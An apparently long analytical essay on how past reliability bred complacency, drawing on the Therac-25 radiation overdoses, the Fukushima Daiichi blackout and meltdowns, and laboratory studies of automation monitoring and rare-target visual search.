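The patient in Marietta felt a "red-hot sensation" and told the technician that she had been burned, but the technician replied that this was impossible. Tim Still, the hospital's physicist, asked AECL whether the machine could fire its electron beam without spreading it. Engineers called back three days later and said it could not. About two weeks after the treatment, the physicist noticed a matching red patch on her back, as if a burn had gone right through her. He later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), compared with about 200 in a normal treatment. The hospital's director of radiation oncology later said the staff had been confused because they had never seen an overdose of that size.

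At Hamilton, the display read "no dose" when the machine paused, so the operator kept pressing P to try again until the fifth pause suspended the treatment. AECL could not reproduce the fault but suspected that a microswitch had briefly failed. It redesigned the switches so that the computer could tolerate one wrong signal, and told hospitals that the machine was now safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. Yet AECL wrote in its final report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be firm about the cause.

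The Yakima patient developed a striped burn on her hip a few months after AECL modified the hospital's machine. The staff X-rayed her heating pad and found that its wires did not match the stripes. Slotted trays in the machine might have matched, but the staff had already thrown away the ones they had used. They wrote to AECL, which replied on 24 February 1986 that the injury "could not have been produced by any malfunction of the Therac-25" or by operator error. The letter gave two pages of technical reasons and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries. By then AECL had investigated the Hamilton injury and received notice of the Marietta patient's lawsuit.

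The first Tyler patient was having his ninth treatment and knew it should not hurt, but he felt something like an electric shock. The operator's display showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units out of the prescribed 202. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. She pressed P to proceed, and the beam hit him again as he was getting up to find help. The doctor who examined him suspected only an electric shock. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, reportedly said it could not overdose anyone, and suggested an electrical problem. According to the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, they also told the hospital they knew of no other overdoses.

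An independent engineering firm then checked the electrical theory, found no grounding fault, and concluded that the machine did not appear capable of shocking a patient. This removed the main alternative explanation for the burn and should have made an overdose seem more likely. But Hager found the machine's calibration satisfactory, and the hospital resumed treatments on 7 April. Four days later the same operator saw Malfunction 54 again, and her patient said he felt "fire" on the side of his face. He died three weeks later, and the first Tyler patient died in August.

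AECL's suggestion about the electricity supply at Tyler attributed the problem to something outside the system, as did the suspicions of an attack that have delayed diagnosis in some computing outages. The microswitch theory placed the fault in the machine, but not in its software, which AECL had trusted enough to leave out of its original safety analysis.

### How Hager reproduced the fault

Hager took the machine out of service at once. The operator remembered exactly what she had typed, and she and Hager repeated it at the console for hours until the error message appeared. In both accidents she had typed "x" for X-rays, the usual treatment, then moved the cursor up and changed it to "e" for electrons. The fault occurred only if she did this quickly.

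*Therac-25 Case Narrative and Teaching Tools* reproduces Hager's memo describing the sequence that triggered the fault. The operator enters X, fills in the dose and time, and moves quickly to the bottom of the screen. She immediately goes back up, changes X to E and 25 million electron volts to 10, returns to the bottom, waits for "beam ready" and turns on the beam. The machine then delivers about 25,000 rads in less than two seconds. An AECL engineer tried to reproduce the fault the next day but couldn't until Hager told him to type faster. Practice had made the operator fast, so an experienced operator could trigger the fault more easily than an engineer testing the machine carefully.

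The error let two parts of the program act on different versions of the same prescription. One part read the type of treatment and set the beam and its magnets, which took about eight seconds. It was supposed to check for changes during that time, but a coding mistake made it stop checking after it set the first magnet. The other part, which moved the turntable, did pick up the later change. The machine could therefore combine an X-ray-strength beam with a turntable set for electrons, while the screen showed the corrected prescription. The software never compared the two settings. The beam also overwhelmed the detectors that measured the dose, so the display showed an underdose.

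The second Yakima accident came from a different error. While preparing a treatment, the program repeatedly added one to a counter, and it checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed the "set" button at one of those moments, with the turntable still in its aiming position. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. Leveson and Turner think that software also probably caused the Hamilton overdose, and an FDA official thought it was this counter error, but nobody can identify the exact fault in the first three accidents.

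### A good record that belonged to the interlocks

AECL had built much of the Therac-25's software from programs for two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, wondered whether the Therac-20 had the same fault. Whenever a new class of students began using his Therac-20, fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble stopped for months. By experimenting, he found that the students' unusual ways of editing a prescription triggered the same software error. The error killed people on the Therac-25, but it only blew a fuse on the Therac-20 because independent circuits prevented the beam from turning on.

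The Therac-20's freedom from overdoses was therefore evidence that its software and interlocks worked together. It could not show that the software was safe alone. Suppose, to take invented figures, that the interlocks stop 999 of every 1,000 dangerous software errors. A patient is harmed only when the software makes an error and the interlocks also fail:

rate of harm = rate of dangerous software errors × 1/1,000

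After 100,000 treatments without an overdose, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the overdose rate of 3 in 100,000, or 0.003 percent. If the interlocks stopped 999 of every 1,000 dangerous software errors, the software could still be making such errors in up to 3 percent of treatments. An engineer who assumed the software alone had prevented overdoses would put that limit at 0.003 percent. If the company then removed the interlocks, the upper limit on the overdose rate would rise to 3 percent, a thousand times higher than the engineer believed.

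A safeguard can in this way make the part it protects look reliable. The interlocks also hid the errors from anyone who counted only injuries. Borger eventually found the fault by counting blown fuses and looking for their cause, which someone could have done years earlier.

AECL already placed great trust in the software when it analyzed the machine's safety in March 1983, before anyone was hurt. The analysis was a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. AECL left out software errors, reasoning that testing and use had reduced them and that programs do not wear out. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justification. The *Case Narrative* explains that the analysts assumed the design was sound because the older programs had run for years without detectable errors.

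Alan Rawlinson, a physicist at a Toronto cancer hospital, thought his whole profession had become complacent. Apart from a few incidents in the 1960s, medical accelerators had been remarkably free of serious radiation accidents. "Perhaps, though, we have been spoiled by this success," he wrote in 1987. Leveson (1995), in *Medical Devices*, similarly says that AECL assumed the software was safe because it was reliable. The software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone.

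That description fits the manufacturer better than the people at the controls. Operators saw faults constantly, and pressing P had become routine because earlier pauses had led only to inconvenience. This was normalisation of deviance. As with the leaking valve at Three Mile Island, a real emergency produced the same kind of signal that staff saw on ordinary days. AECL had received warnings too. Its quality control manager testified that clinics had found problems with the cursor-up key in early 1985 and again that summer, and that AECL believed it had fixed them. It is unknown whether those problems were related to the Tyler accidents.

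After Hamilton, AECL's confidence rested on a calculation as well as on past success. David Judd, the physicist at Yakima, says in *Fatal Dose* (Rose, 1994) that the letter promising an improvement of five orders of magnitude persuaded his staff to rule out the machine. That figure came from an analysis of the new switches, and AECL stood by it after a patient had been injured, an experience that should have reduced its confidence. Drawing on 30 years of investigating accidents, Leveson (2017) wrote in *The Therac-25* that people seem to believe "a calculated number more than actual experience".

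### Poor software practice, lawsuits and missing reports

Poor software practice explains why the errors existed. One person wrote the program over several years, with very little documentation, and AECL had no single test plan for it. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but conceded under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) calls a race condition, an error that depends on the timing of events, the "root cause" of the accidents. Leveson and Turner reject that kind of explanation. They argue that complex software always contains another error and that the machine should not have depended on software alone. The second Yakima overdose supports their argument, because fixing the Tyler error alone would not have prevented it.

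The same poor practice slowed the diagnosis, because the machine kept no adequate log of what its software had done and investigators could not distinguish a programming error from a brief sensor fault. Even an engineer who doubted the software would have struggled to identify this error from a single accident. But inadequate logging does not explain why AECL told hospitals that an overdose was impossible instead of saying that it did not know.

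Fear of lawsuits is a possible reason for AECL's denials. Still told Rose that after he mentioned the Marietta injury to colleagues and a professional body, AECL phoned to warn him that this was libel unless he had proof. The patient sued, and AECL settled when her lawyer moved to question its staff under oath. A company facing such a claim might deny knowing of other accidents, whatever its engineers believed. But AECL's engineers told Still in June 1985, months before the lawsuit, that improper scanning was impossible, and the safety analysis was already two years old. Legal caution may explain some of AECL's later silence, but it cannot explain that first denial. AECL told Rose that it had reacted quickly to accidents "during the 1986 to 1988 time-frame", a period that leaves out the first three. It also said that Leveson and Turner's article contained inaccuracies, but declined to identify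 them.

Poor communication inside the company is another possibility. FDA investigators noted that AECL had no mechanism for following up reports of suspected accidents. The *Case Narrative* finds no evidence that news of the Marietta lawsuit reached the engineers who dealt with later injuries. Confidence in the machine may have made a follow-up procedure seem unnecessary.

Hospitals also knew too little about one another's accidents. American rules required manufacturers and importers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries to the FDA. A government study found that the FDA heard about less than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. When AECL wrote to American users about the turntable after the Hamilton accident, it did not mention that a patient had been hurt.

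Missing reports make a large difference to a diagnosis. Suppose the Yakima staff had started with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the machine was overdosing patients, and an unexplained burn was ten times as likely if it was. Their patient's burn would have raised the probability to only about 1 percent. Also knowing about similar burns at Marietta and Hamilton would have raised it to about 50 percent. AECL had the information to make that calculation, but the Yakima staff did not.

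Success therefore explains the removal of the interlocks and the neglect of the software better than it explains the slow response, which was due at least as much to missing logs and to reports that AECL did not connect or share. AECL may also have removed the interlocks to save money, since Leveson and Turner note that some companies think hardware backups are not worth the expense.

The delay mainly endangered later patients. It made little difference to those already overdosed, because the beam did its damage within seconds. In November 1985 the Canadian regulator asked AECL to install an independent check on the turntable and to make dose-rate faults suspend treatment instead of pausing it. AECL did not install the check and only cut the number of permitted retries from five to three. Suspending treatment might have spared the first Tyler patient his second exposure. An AECL manager later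 said that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the 1987 Yakima overdose, but the company had not yet installed them.

### Hardware protection and reporting by users

AECL's first remedy was a letter on 15 April 1986 telling hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape its contacts open. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger, and required a new warning and a full plan of correction. Meanwhile, the hospitals' physicists formed a user group and began adding their own safeguards. A Vancouver clinic had added a hardware interlock that AECL called redundant, and a Toronto hospital, before treating anyone with its machine, fitted a monitor to cut off excessive doses.

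After the second Yakima overdose, American and Canadian regulators had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine use of the machine. At a meeting in March 1987, the physicists insisted on hardware protection regardless of any changes to the software. The final plan, in July, included these measures:

- a hardware circuit, independent of the software, that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse
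- a device that let operators see the turntable's exact position
- an interlock to confirm that the target and filter were in place for X-ray treatment
- a full suspension of treatment after any fault in the dose-measuring system
- error messages that operators could understand

Judd and an AECL representative then tried to cause an accident on the refitted machine at Yakima. According to Rose, they disconnected the safety mechanisms one by one, reactivated the cursor-up key and reloaded the old software, but the new dose monitor still shut the machine down. This tested the monitor under the conditions in which a patient would need it. The Tyler hospital still refused to use its machine again and returned it for a refund.

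Rose found no further accidents on the refitted machines by 1994. Because the machines again had independent hardware protection, that record is weak evidence about their software. In its revised safety analysis, AECL still assigned every kind of software fault the same failure rate, which it justified by the software's past performance. Edward Miller, the FDA official who worked on the case, was more cautious. He wrote that the machines had run for thousands of hours without an accident before these errors appeared, so designers must prevent catastrophic results when software fails.

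In 1990 American law began requiring hospitals to report such incidents to both the manufacturer and the FDA. This addressed the problem at Yakima, where the staff had depended on AECL to tell them about other injuries. But in 2017 Leveson judged that the FDA emphasized reporting accidents with these machines more than preventing them. She wrote that radiation overdoses were still occurring and that engineers in medicine, aviation and nuclear power still often replaced hardware interlocks with software.

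## Fukushima Daiichi, 2011: a long power loss that was not planned for

AECL left software errors out of its safety analysis because the software had run for years without known trouble. Japanese nuclear regulators left long power failures out of their safety guidance for a similar reason. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake cut off outside electricity to Fukushima Daiichi, the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) six-reactor plant about 250 kilometres north of Tokyo. Emergency generators started as intended, but within an hour a tsunami flooded nearly all of them, along with many of the batteries. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

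### Reliable power as a reason not to plan

Much of a reactor's cooling equipment runs on alternating current (AC), which comes from the grid or, if the grid fails, from diesel generators. In 1990 Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission issued design guidance that covered the loss of both. Guideline 27, quoted in The Japan Times' *Long-term power loss not foreseen in nuclear guidelines* (2011), required plants to be able to shut down and cool their reactors during a "short-term" loss of all AC power. For a long loss, "no particular considerations are necessary", because operators could expect the power lines or generators to be repaired. According to a translation posted in an online discussion, *Fukushima Management and Government Performance*, the commentary added that designers did not have to assume a total loss at all if the emergency supply was reliable enough.

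Under the guidance, plants therefore did not have to work out how to cool a reactor, read its instruments and operate its valves during a blackout that continued after the first repairs. A spokesman for the regulator said the guidance was not binding, but the nuclear expert Kenzo Miya told the newspaper that utilities had to follow it to get permission to build.

Reliable power lines and generators are evidence that blackouts will be rare, but little evidence of how long a severe one would last. Past repairs had dealt with ordinary faults. The tsunami wrecked the equipment and covered the roads with debris, which delayed the people and vehicles needed for repairs.

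Regulators had a chance to change the guidance soon after issuing it. *Watchdog let utilities justify omitting nuclear plant power supply safety steps* (The Japan Times, 2012) reports that in October 1992, officials reviewing the guidance asked utilities to "write a composition" on why plants need not prepare for long blackouts. TEPCO's text went into the review group's report, and no new measures followed. Because the officials requested a justification for a conclusion they had already chosen, this looks more like a regulator avoiding a dispute than sincere confidence.

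American regulators reached the opposite conclusion from a worse record. NRC's *Station Blackout* explains that emergency generators had often failed to start or keep running, and that several plants had lost all outside power. The NRC then required every plant to be able to withstand and recover from a blackout of a specified length, according to its guide to the rule. This fits the argument about success, since repeated small failures had kept the danger in view. But American utilities had also called a combined loss of grid and generators extremely unlikely, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Dark and Dangerous*, and the NRC overruled them. A blackout then occurred at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in March 1990. A regulator more willing to overrule the industry could explain the difference between the two countries just as well as their different experience of failures could.

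TEPCO's response to a blackout at a nuclear plant in Taiwan is better evidence of confidence, because the company wrote it ten years before its own accident. In March 2001 the Maanshan plant lost outside power and its emergency generators failed to start. According to TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013), the company told regulators at the time that a similar accident was very unlikely "because inspections and maintenance are appropriately performed", and that staff could deal with one at an early stage. The regulators accepted this and closed the matter.

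TEPCO had also studied a flood that cut power at the Blayais plant in France in 1999. It asked why the flood walls had failed but not how a flood could remove every source of power at once. It now says it was trapped by the assumption in the guideline that long blackouts were very unlikely in Japan. That reasoning was circular, since TEPCO had helped write the justification for leaving the guideline unchanged.

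### The isolation condenser at Unit 1

Unit 1, the oldest reactor at the plant, had a cooling device called an isolation condenser that needed no pumps. Steam rose from the reactor through pipes submerged in a tank of cold water, condensed, and drained back into the reactor, a process called natural circulation. The water in the tank boiled off through vents in the outside wall, but the condenser could in theory keep running as long as someone refilled the tank.

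There were two such circuits, each with four valves that all had to be open. Two of the four were inside the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, where nobody could reach them. According to *A Human and Organizational Factors Perspective on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2015), a study by the French nuclear safety institute IRSN, a failsafe closed the valves if they lost power. Losing power could therefore stop the condenser, even though it could run without electricity.

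Unit 1's isolation condenser started automatically after the earthquake. Operators switched it on and off to keep the reactor from cooling by more than 55°C an hour, and TEPCO's *Status of heat removal in the isolation condenser at Unit-1* records that it happened to be off just before the blackout. The Science Council of Japan (2017) concluded that the valves almost fully closed when the power failed, and that the condenser did not work from then on.

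The windowless control room shared by Units 1 and 2 went almost completely dark, and its indicators faded out. Forecasters had warned of waves of three metres, later six, and the buildings stood ten metres above the sea. The operators did not at first think that the tsunami had reached the generators. This was the reverse of external attribution, because they were slow to consider a cause that did lie outside the plant.

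The plant's superintendent, Masao Yoshida, directed the response from an emergency centre in another building. The people there believed until about midnight that the condenser was working.

| Time | What happened at Unit 1 | What the emergency centre made of it |
|---|---|---|
| 16:42 to 16:56 | A water gauge came back on and showed the level falling from 90 to 150 cm below normal | Engineers predicted that the water would reach the top of the core at about 18:00, but not all the leaders learned of this |
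| 16:44 | A worker saw steam coming from a condenser pipe | Took it as a sign that the condenser was running |
| 18:18 | Lamps showed that the outer valves were closed, and operators opened them | Heard that "injection had commenced" |
| 18:25 | The steam faded, and operators closed a valve in case the tank was empty | The leaders did not hear of it |
| 21:19 to 22:00 | A gauge showed water 20 cm, then 55 cm, above the fuel | Believed the readings, which were wrong |
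| 23:50 | Pressure in the containment was above its permitted maximum | Realised that Unit 1 was in serious trouble |

The operators in the control room were much more doubtful. At about 17:50, some set out to check the condenser's tank but turned back when they met unexpected radiation at the door of the reactor building. Yasunobu Takinami later interviewed Ikuo Izawa, the shift supervisor, and found that the operators had listened for the condenser's characteristic noise and looked for its steam because they suspected it had stopped.

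The centre's leaders had less information, and TEPCO says that most of them guessed the condenser would keep working because it needed no power supply. They worried more about Unit 2, where a steam-driven pump was still cooling the reactor. At about 21:00, Yoshida warned the authorities that the water in Unit 2 would probably fall to the level of the fuel. According to TEPCO's later computer analysis, the core of Unit 1 had been uncovered since about 18:10 and had been sustaining damage since about 18:50.

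Most of the signs were weak evidence because they fit both the belief that the condenser was working and the belief that it had stopped. Fading steam could mean that the condenser had stopped, or that it had worked well enough to use up its water. A slowly falling water level could mean that the condenser was partly working. The water gauge that came back on in the evening was misleading, probably because the meltdown had distorted its reading. As at Three Mile Island, the gauge showed a reassuring water level while the core was already being destroyed.

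Anyone who had watched the condenser run would have known how much steam to expect. But according to IRSN, none of Unit 1's operators had ever used it before that day, although the unit had been in commercial operation for almost 40 years. Nuke Info Tokyo's *Government Investigation Committee Releases Interim Report* quotes a government-appointed investigation committee, which found that nobody at the plant had many years' experience with the condenser and that the operators had "only exchanged oral accounts" of the little experience there was. The operators had received some training, but the committee did not believe it had been effective.

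*The official report of the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012), produced by a separate commission appointed by parliament, states that TEPCO had no manual or training programme for the condenser. That conflicts with the committee's account and with IRSN's statement that the operators followed emergency procedures when they ran it before the tsunami. Most likely, there were instructions for running the condenser with power, but none for working out whether it was running once power was lost. On either account, nobody had had reason to use the condenser during the plant's long operation before the accident, and TEPCO had not made up for this with realistic practice.

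The centre's error lasted more than eight hours, but it is hard to say how much harm it did. Nobody could have opened the inner valves by hand, so Takinami blames the design rather than the operators. The parliamentary commission concluded that, given the poor training and preparation, it was "impossible to change the course of events" once all power was lost.

A correct diagnosis might still have led to other cooling sooner. At 20:50 the operators started a diesel fire pump connected to the reactor, but the pressure inside was ten times what the pump could deliver. They could have lowered the pressure by opening a relief valve with about 120 volts of batteries, but IRSN found no evidence that they clearly asked the emergency centre for help with this. Fresh water began to enter the reactor only at 5:46 the next morning, 14 hours after the power failed. If the centre had given Unit 1 priority,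 water might have entered earlier, though probably not before the damage began. Fukushima is therefore weaker evidence that delay adds to the harm than Three Mile Island, where the crew only had to close a valve or leave the pumps running.

### The "safety myth" and other reasons for doing nothing

In its final report, the government committee blamed a "myth of nuclear safety", as quoted in Rappler's *Japan, TEPCO ignored nuclear accident risks*. Utilities and officials had not taken the danger seriously because they assumed Japan's reactors would never have a severe accident. According to The Independent (2012), the committee found that because of this myth TEPCO had made "no attempt" to prepare for a disaster. The parliamentary commission found that regulators were so committed to the idea that plants were safe that they were reluctant to write new rules. TEPCO has admitted to "arrogance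 and overconfidence".

The records behind this confidence were too short to support it. TEPCO says that tsunami research on that coast covered about 400 years, while nuclear plant designers could generally ignore only events expected less than once in a million years. By the rule of three, 400 years without a larger wave are compatible with a yearly chance of up to 3/400, or 0.75 percent. At that upper limit, the chance of a larger wave during the 40 years that Unit 1 had been running would be about one in four.

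TEPCO had more than old records to go on, and at least some of its staff could conceive of such an accident. In 2008 they calculated that an earthquake off Fukushima could produce a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres; the wave that struck three years later was about 14 metres high. The company estimated that a protective embankment would cost tens of billions of yen, decided that it could not verify the tsunami calculation, and in 2009 asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review the assumptions.

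The company, analyzing its own motives, gave several other reasons for the delay. Managers cared most about keeping the reactors running, and extra precautions would have added to costs and workloads. Residents were suing to revoke a plant's operating permit, and utilities feared that new safety rules would help such lawsuits. Staff also assumed that acknowledging any need for tsunami protection would imply that the existing plant was unsafe. The government committee described the same difficulty as a paradox in which people resist safety improvements because these seem to condemn past practice.

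A manager who privately thinks a blackout is possible may still oppose preparing for one, because the company has told its neighbours that it cannot happen and preparing would imply that the plant had been dangerous. The term "safety myth" covers both this public position and the sincere belief that there is no danger, but only the belief fits the argument that success erodes preparedness. Years of good results make the public position harder to give up, but companies and officials had adopted it to get plants built and keep them open.

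Regulators had little incentive to challenge the argument that long blackouts were unlikely. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the parliamentary commission concluded that the industry had captured the agency. The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, also blamed Japanese culture, citing "reflexive obedience" and a reluctance to question authority. But American utilities had made the same argument about blackouts, so national culture cannot be the main reason for it. Kurokawa also wrote that covering up small accidents had become accepted practice. If so, the safety record that reassured the public looked good partly because it left out some of those accidents.

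Yotaro Hatamura, the government committee's chairman, suggested in *The 6th Press Briefing of the Investigation Committee* (2011) that people have to limit what they consider in order to think at all, and then forget that anything lies beyond the limit. This explanation requires neither past success nor bad faith. Guideline 27 set such a limit in 1990 by excluding long blackouts. Confidence in reliable power explains that exclusion, but cost, lawsuits and a compliant regulator better explain why the guideline stayed in place after Blayais, Maanshan and the tsunami calculation.

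### Equipment that works whatever the cause

Traditional safety design relied on duplicates, such as a second generator in case the first failed. In a hypothetical plant, each of two generators fails in 1 of every 100 emergencies. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1 of 10,000. But if 1 emergency in 1,000 also floods the basement that holds the generators, the plant loses both in about 11 of 10,000. With a third generator in the same basement, the plant still loses all three in about 10 of 10,000. With a portable generator on high ground instead, it loses all three in only about 1 of 10,000, even if the portable one fails a tenth of the time.

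One generator at Fukushima Daiichi's Unit 6 was air-cooled, so it did not depend on the seawater pumps that the tsunami destroyed. It kept running, and staff used its power to cool both Unit 5 and Unit 6. In its reform plan, TEPCO accordingly prioritized using different types of equipment in separate locations over adding duplicates, and proposed portable equipment alongside permanent installations. Staff can use portable equipment, like symptom-based procedures, without first establishing what went wrong.

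American plants had begun preparing in this way because, after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered them to plan how to keep reactors cool even if a fire or explosion destroyed a large part of the site. TEPCO acknowledges that these measures closely resembled what its staff improvised in 2011, when they injected water from fire engines and powered gauges with car batteries. Its visitors to American plants had not noticed the measures, and Japanese regulators had not passed them on. The parliamentary commission thought the measures might have prevented the accident.

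The improvisation also showed that equipment is of little use to people who have not practised with it. Yoshida understood almost at once that the blackout exceeded anything in the plans. At 17:12 he suggested using fire engines, because he remembered outdoor pipes breaking after an earthquake at another TEPCO plant. But the accident manuals did not mention fire engines, so no emergency team was clearly responsible for them. Only one of the plant's three engines still worked, and no TEPCO employee was qualified to operate it. The subcontractor's crew drove it out at about two in the morning but could not find the connection in the debris. Power supply trucks that had arrived the previous evening had the wrong connectors.

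The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) found that staff had lacked adequate procedures and training for an extended loss of all on-site power. TEPCO planned to have more of its own employees able to drive the fire engines and power trucks and install temporary equipment. The company also reorganised its emergency teams, which had not been designed for several reactors failing at once, and promised repeated training. Staff had rehearsed evacuating to a car park the week before the accident, and they did so correctly after the earthquake. The new drills have to cover harder tasks, such as connecting a pump at night among wreckage.

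INPO (2012) drew the general lesson that plants should prepare for the unexpected. Plans show only what operators intend to do, so it would take realistic timed drills or another long blackout to measure how far the reforms have improved the response. Ten years after the accident, a new independent commission examined what had changed. Suzuki, in *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, writes that its aims included finding out whether safety regulation had overcome the "safety myth" and whether TEPCO had changed its culture. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident warned that after a decade people were likely to forget why the accident had happened and return to their old habits.

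## Experiments on people who watch systems that rarely fail

Psychologists give some people a reliable machine and others an erratic one, then count how many faults each group catches. This is a small-scale version of a comparison nobody can make for the operators at Fukushima Daiichi, who might have reacted differently if they had already lived through several blackouts. These experiments mostly test for complacency, because participants only have to notice a fault and press a key. They provide much less evidence about what people do once they know something is wrong.

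### Gauges in a simulated cockpit

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) described the best-known experiment on automation and complacency, which Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in a journal the following year. Twenty-four adults did three jobs at once on a computer screen. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, switched pumps on and off to hold the fuel in two tanks at a set level, and watched four gauges whose pointers sometimes drifted out of range. Software usually caught the drift, lit a red warning and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key.

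The pointers drifted 16 times in every ten-minute block. For some participants, the software detected the same number of drifts in every block, either 14 (87.5 percent) or 9 (56.25 percent). For the others, it alternated between those two levels from block to block. The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

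Participants with the alternating software were soon catching more than 80 percent of the faults it missed. Those with the constant software caught far fewer, and the gap was clear within about 20 minutes. After 100 minutes the experimenters switched the software off for the rest of the experiment, to imitate a complete failure. The people who had used constant software then improved but still did worse than the others, although both groups had done equally well by hand during practice. This last stage is the closest to success-induced unpreparedness, because it suggests that a habit of not looking can persist even after the software fails.

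The constant software's level of reliability made no significant difference. People who had to catch seven faults in every block did about as badly as people who had to catch two. Taken at face value, this means predictability dulls attention, whether the machine works well or badly. Parasuraman and colleagues drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, a fixed view of a device that people form when they first use it and strengthen each time it behaves the same way. That would fit the Therac-25 operators, who stopped worrying about error messages on a machine that produced dozens a day. But the experiment divided 24 people among four versions of the software, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of reliability.

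Complacency may not be the right word for this. When watching the gauges was their only job, people caught failures very efficiently at every level of reliability. Someone with three jobs who spends less time on the one that software is already doing may be dividing their attention sensibly. If so, the people who neglected the gauges should have done better at the other two jobs, but they did not. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review of such studies, also gives attention the central role and treats complacency as a product of the person, the situation and the machine together.

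Even the better software in this experiment failed every five minutes, which is too often for any airline or power plant to accept. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made the automation fail only once per session. People who had several tasks to do were less likely to catch the failure if it came late in the session than if it came early.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested more realistic levels of reliability. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays, and the experimenters also checked whether they noticed the one automation failure in three sessions. In both studies, participants trusted the system more and monitored it less well as its reliability increased. Their monitoring also worsened with experience and was worst on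 the displays that demanded the most thought. This conflicts with the earlier finding that reliability made no difference, perhaps because the earlier experiment did not include reliable enough software.

The decline with experience is the best laboratory support for the idea that a run of success weakens monitoring, but boredom over three sessions could produce a similar decline without anyone coming to think failure implausible. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, also found that operators who reported more trust and confidence in automation monitored it less well, as the argument predicts. This correlation does not establish that trust caused the poor monitoring.

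In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people monitored three automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70, 85 and 95 percent, and caught about the same share of failures on each. Eye tracking showed that they also divided their attention almost equally among the displays. They seem to have formed one opinion of the whole system instead of judging each display separately. This result differs from Bailey and Scerbo's but does not contradict it, because no participant had a system that was dependable throughout. It suggests that people may not neglect a very reliable instrument if the ones beside it often fail.

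The same participants overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm attracts attention, but a miss leaves the display looking normal. Many of the most important safeguards also look normal when they fail, as the relief valve at Three Mile Island did when its indicator light went out.

A machine can also get worse gradually. In an experiment with 60 people, a decision aid started at either 75 or 90 percent accuracy and in some conditions silently lost 5 or 10 percentage points. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, a new analysis of the data, found that people were less likely to report small losses when the aid had started at 90 percent. A fall from 90 to 85 percent should be easier to notice than a fall from 75 to 70, because it raises errors by half, from 10 to 15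 in 100, rather than by a fifth. Trust in the better aid could explain why people reported its decline less often. But people who report a decline only after seeing a certain number of errors would also take longer to report it in the better aid, regardless of how much they trusted it.

### Rare objects in crowded pictures

A pointer may drift back before anyone looks at it, but the images in medical screening, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, stay in view until the examiner decides to move on. People still miss rare objects in images that stay in view. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for targets in pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. They missed 7 percent of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in 100 did. Wolfe and his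 colleagues proposed that people who keep correctly answering "no" give up each search a little sooner, until they stop before they would have found the target.

Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff offered a less worrying explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. Twenty young adults looked for a tool, such as a hammer or a saw, among toys, clothes, birds and fruit. They went through 1,400 pictures in about 80 minutes, averaging under three seconds on each. Half the participants could press a key to reverse the answer they had just given.

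| Pictures containing a tool | Misses without the correction key | Misses with the key, before corrections | Misses with the key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Corrections removed more than 60 percent of the misses when tools were rarest. Participants had often seen the tool but had already pressed the key for "no". Even people without a correction key slowed down after a miss, although nobody had told them they were wrong. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity causes errors of action more than errors of perception, and that it has no effect on misses when people can correct themselves. The second conclusion is too strong, because misses after correction still rose from 4 to 10 percent, and ten people per group were too few to show whether that rise was due to chance.

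Haste probably doesn't fully explain the misses either. When Wolfe and his colleagues later penalised people for answering too fast, miss rates stayed fairly high. Fleck and Mitroff replied that the penalty might have led people to start searching later instead of searching for longer. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues tested 60 people and attributed most misses to attention drifting away from the task. It is less clear that a reliable machine causes this drift. Researchers at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA expected more reliable automation to increase mind wandering, but *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, their study of only 16 people, reports that the two were independent.

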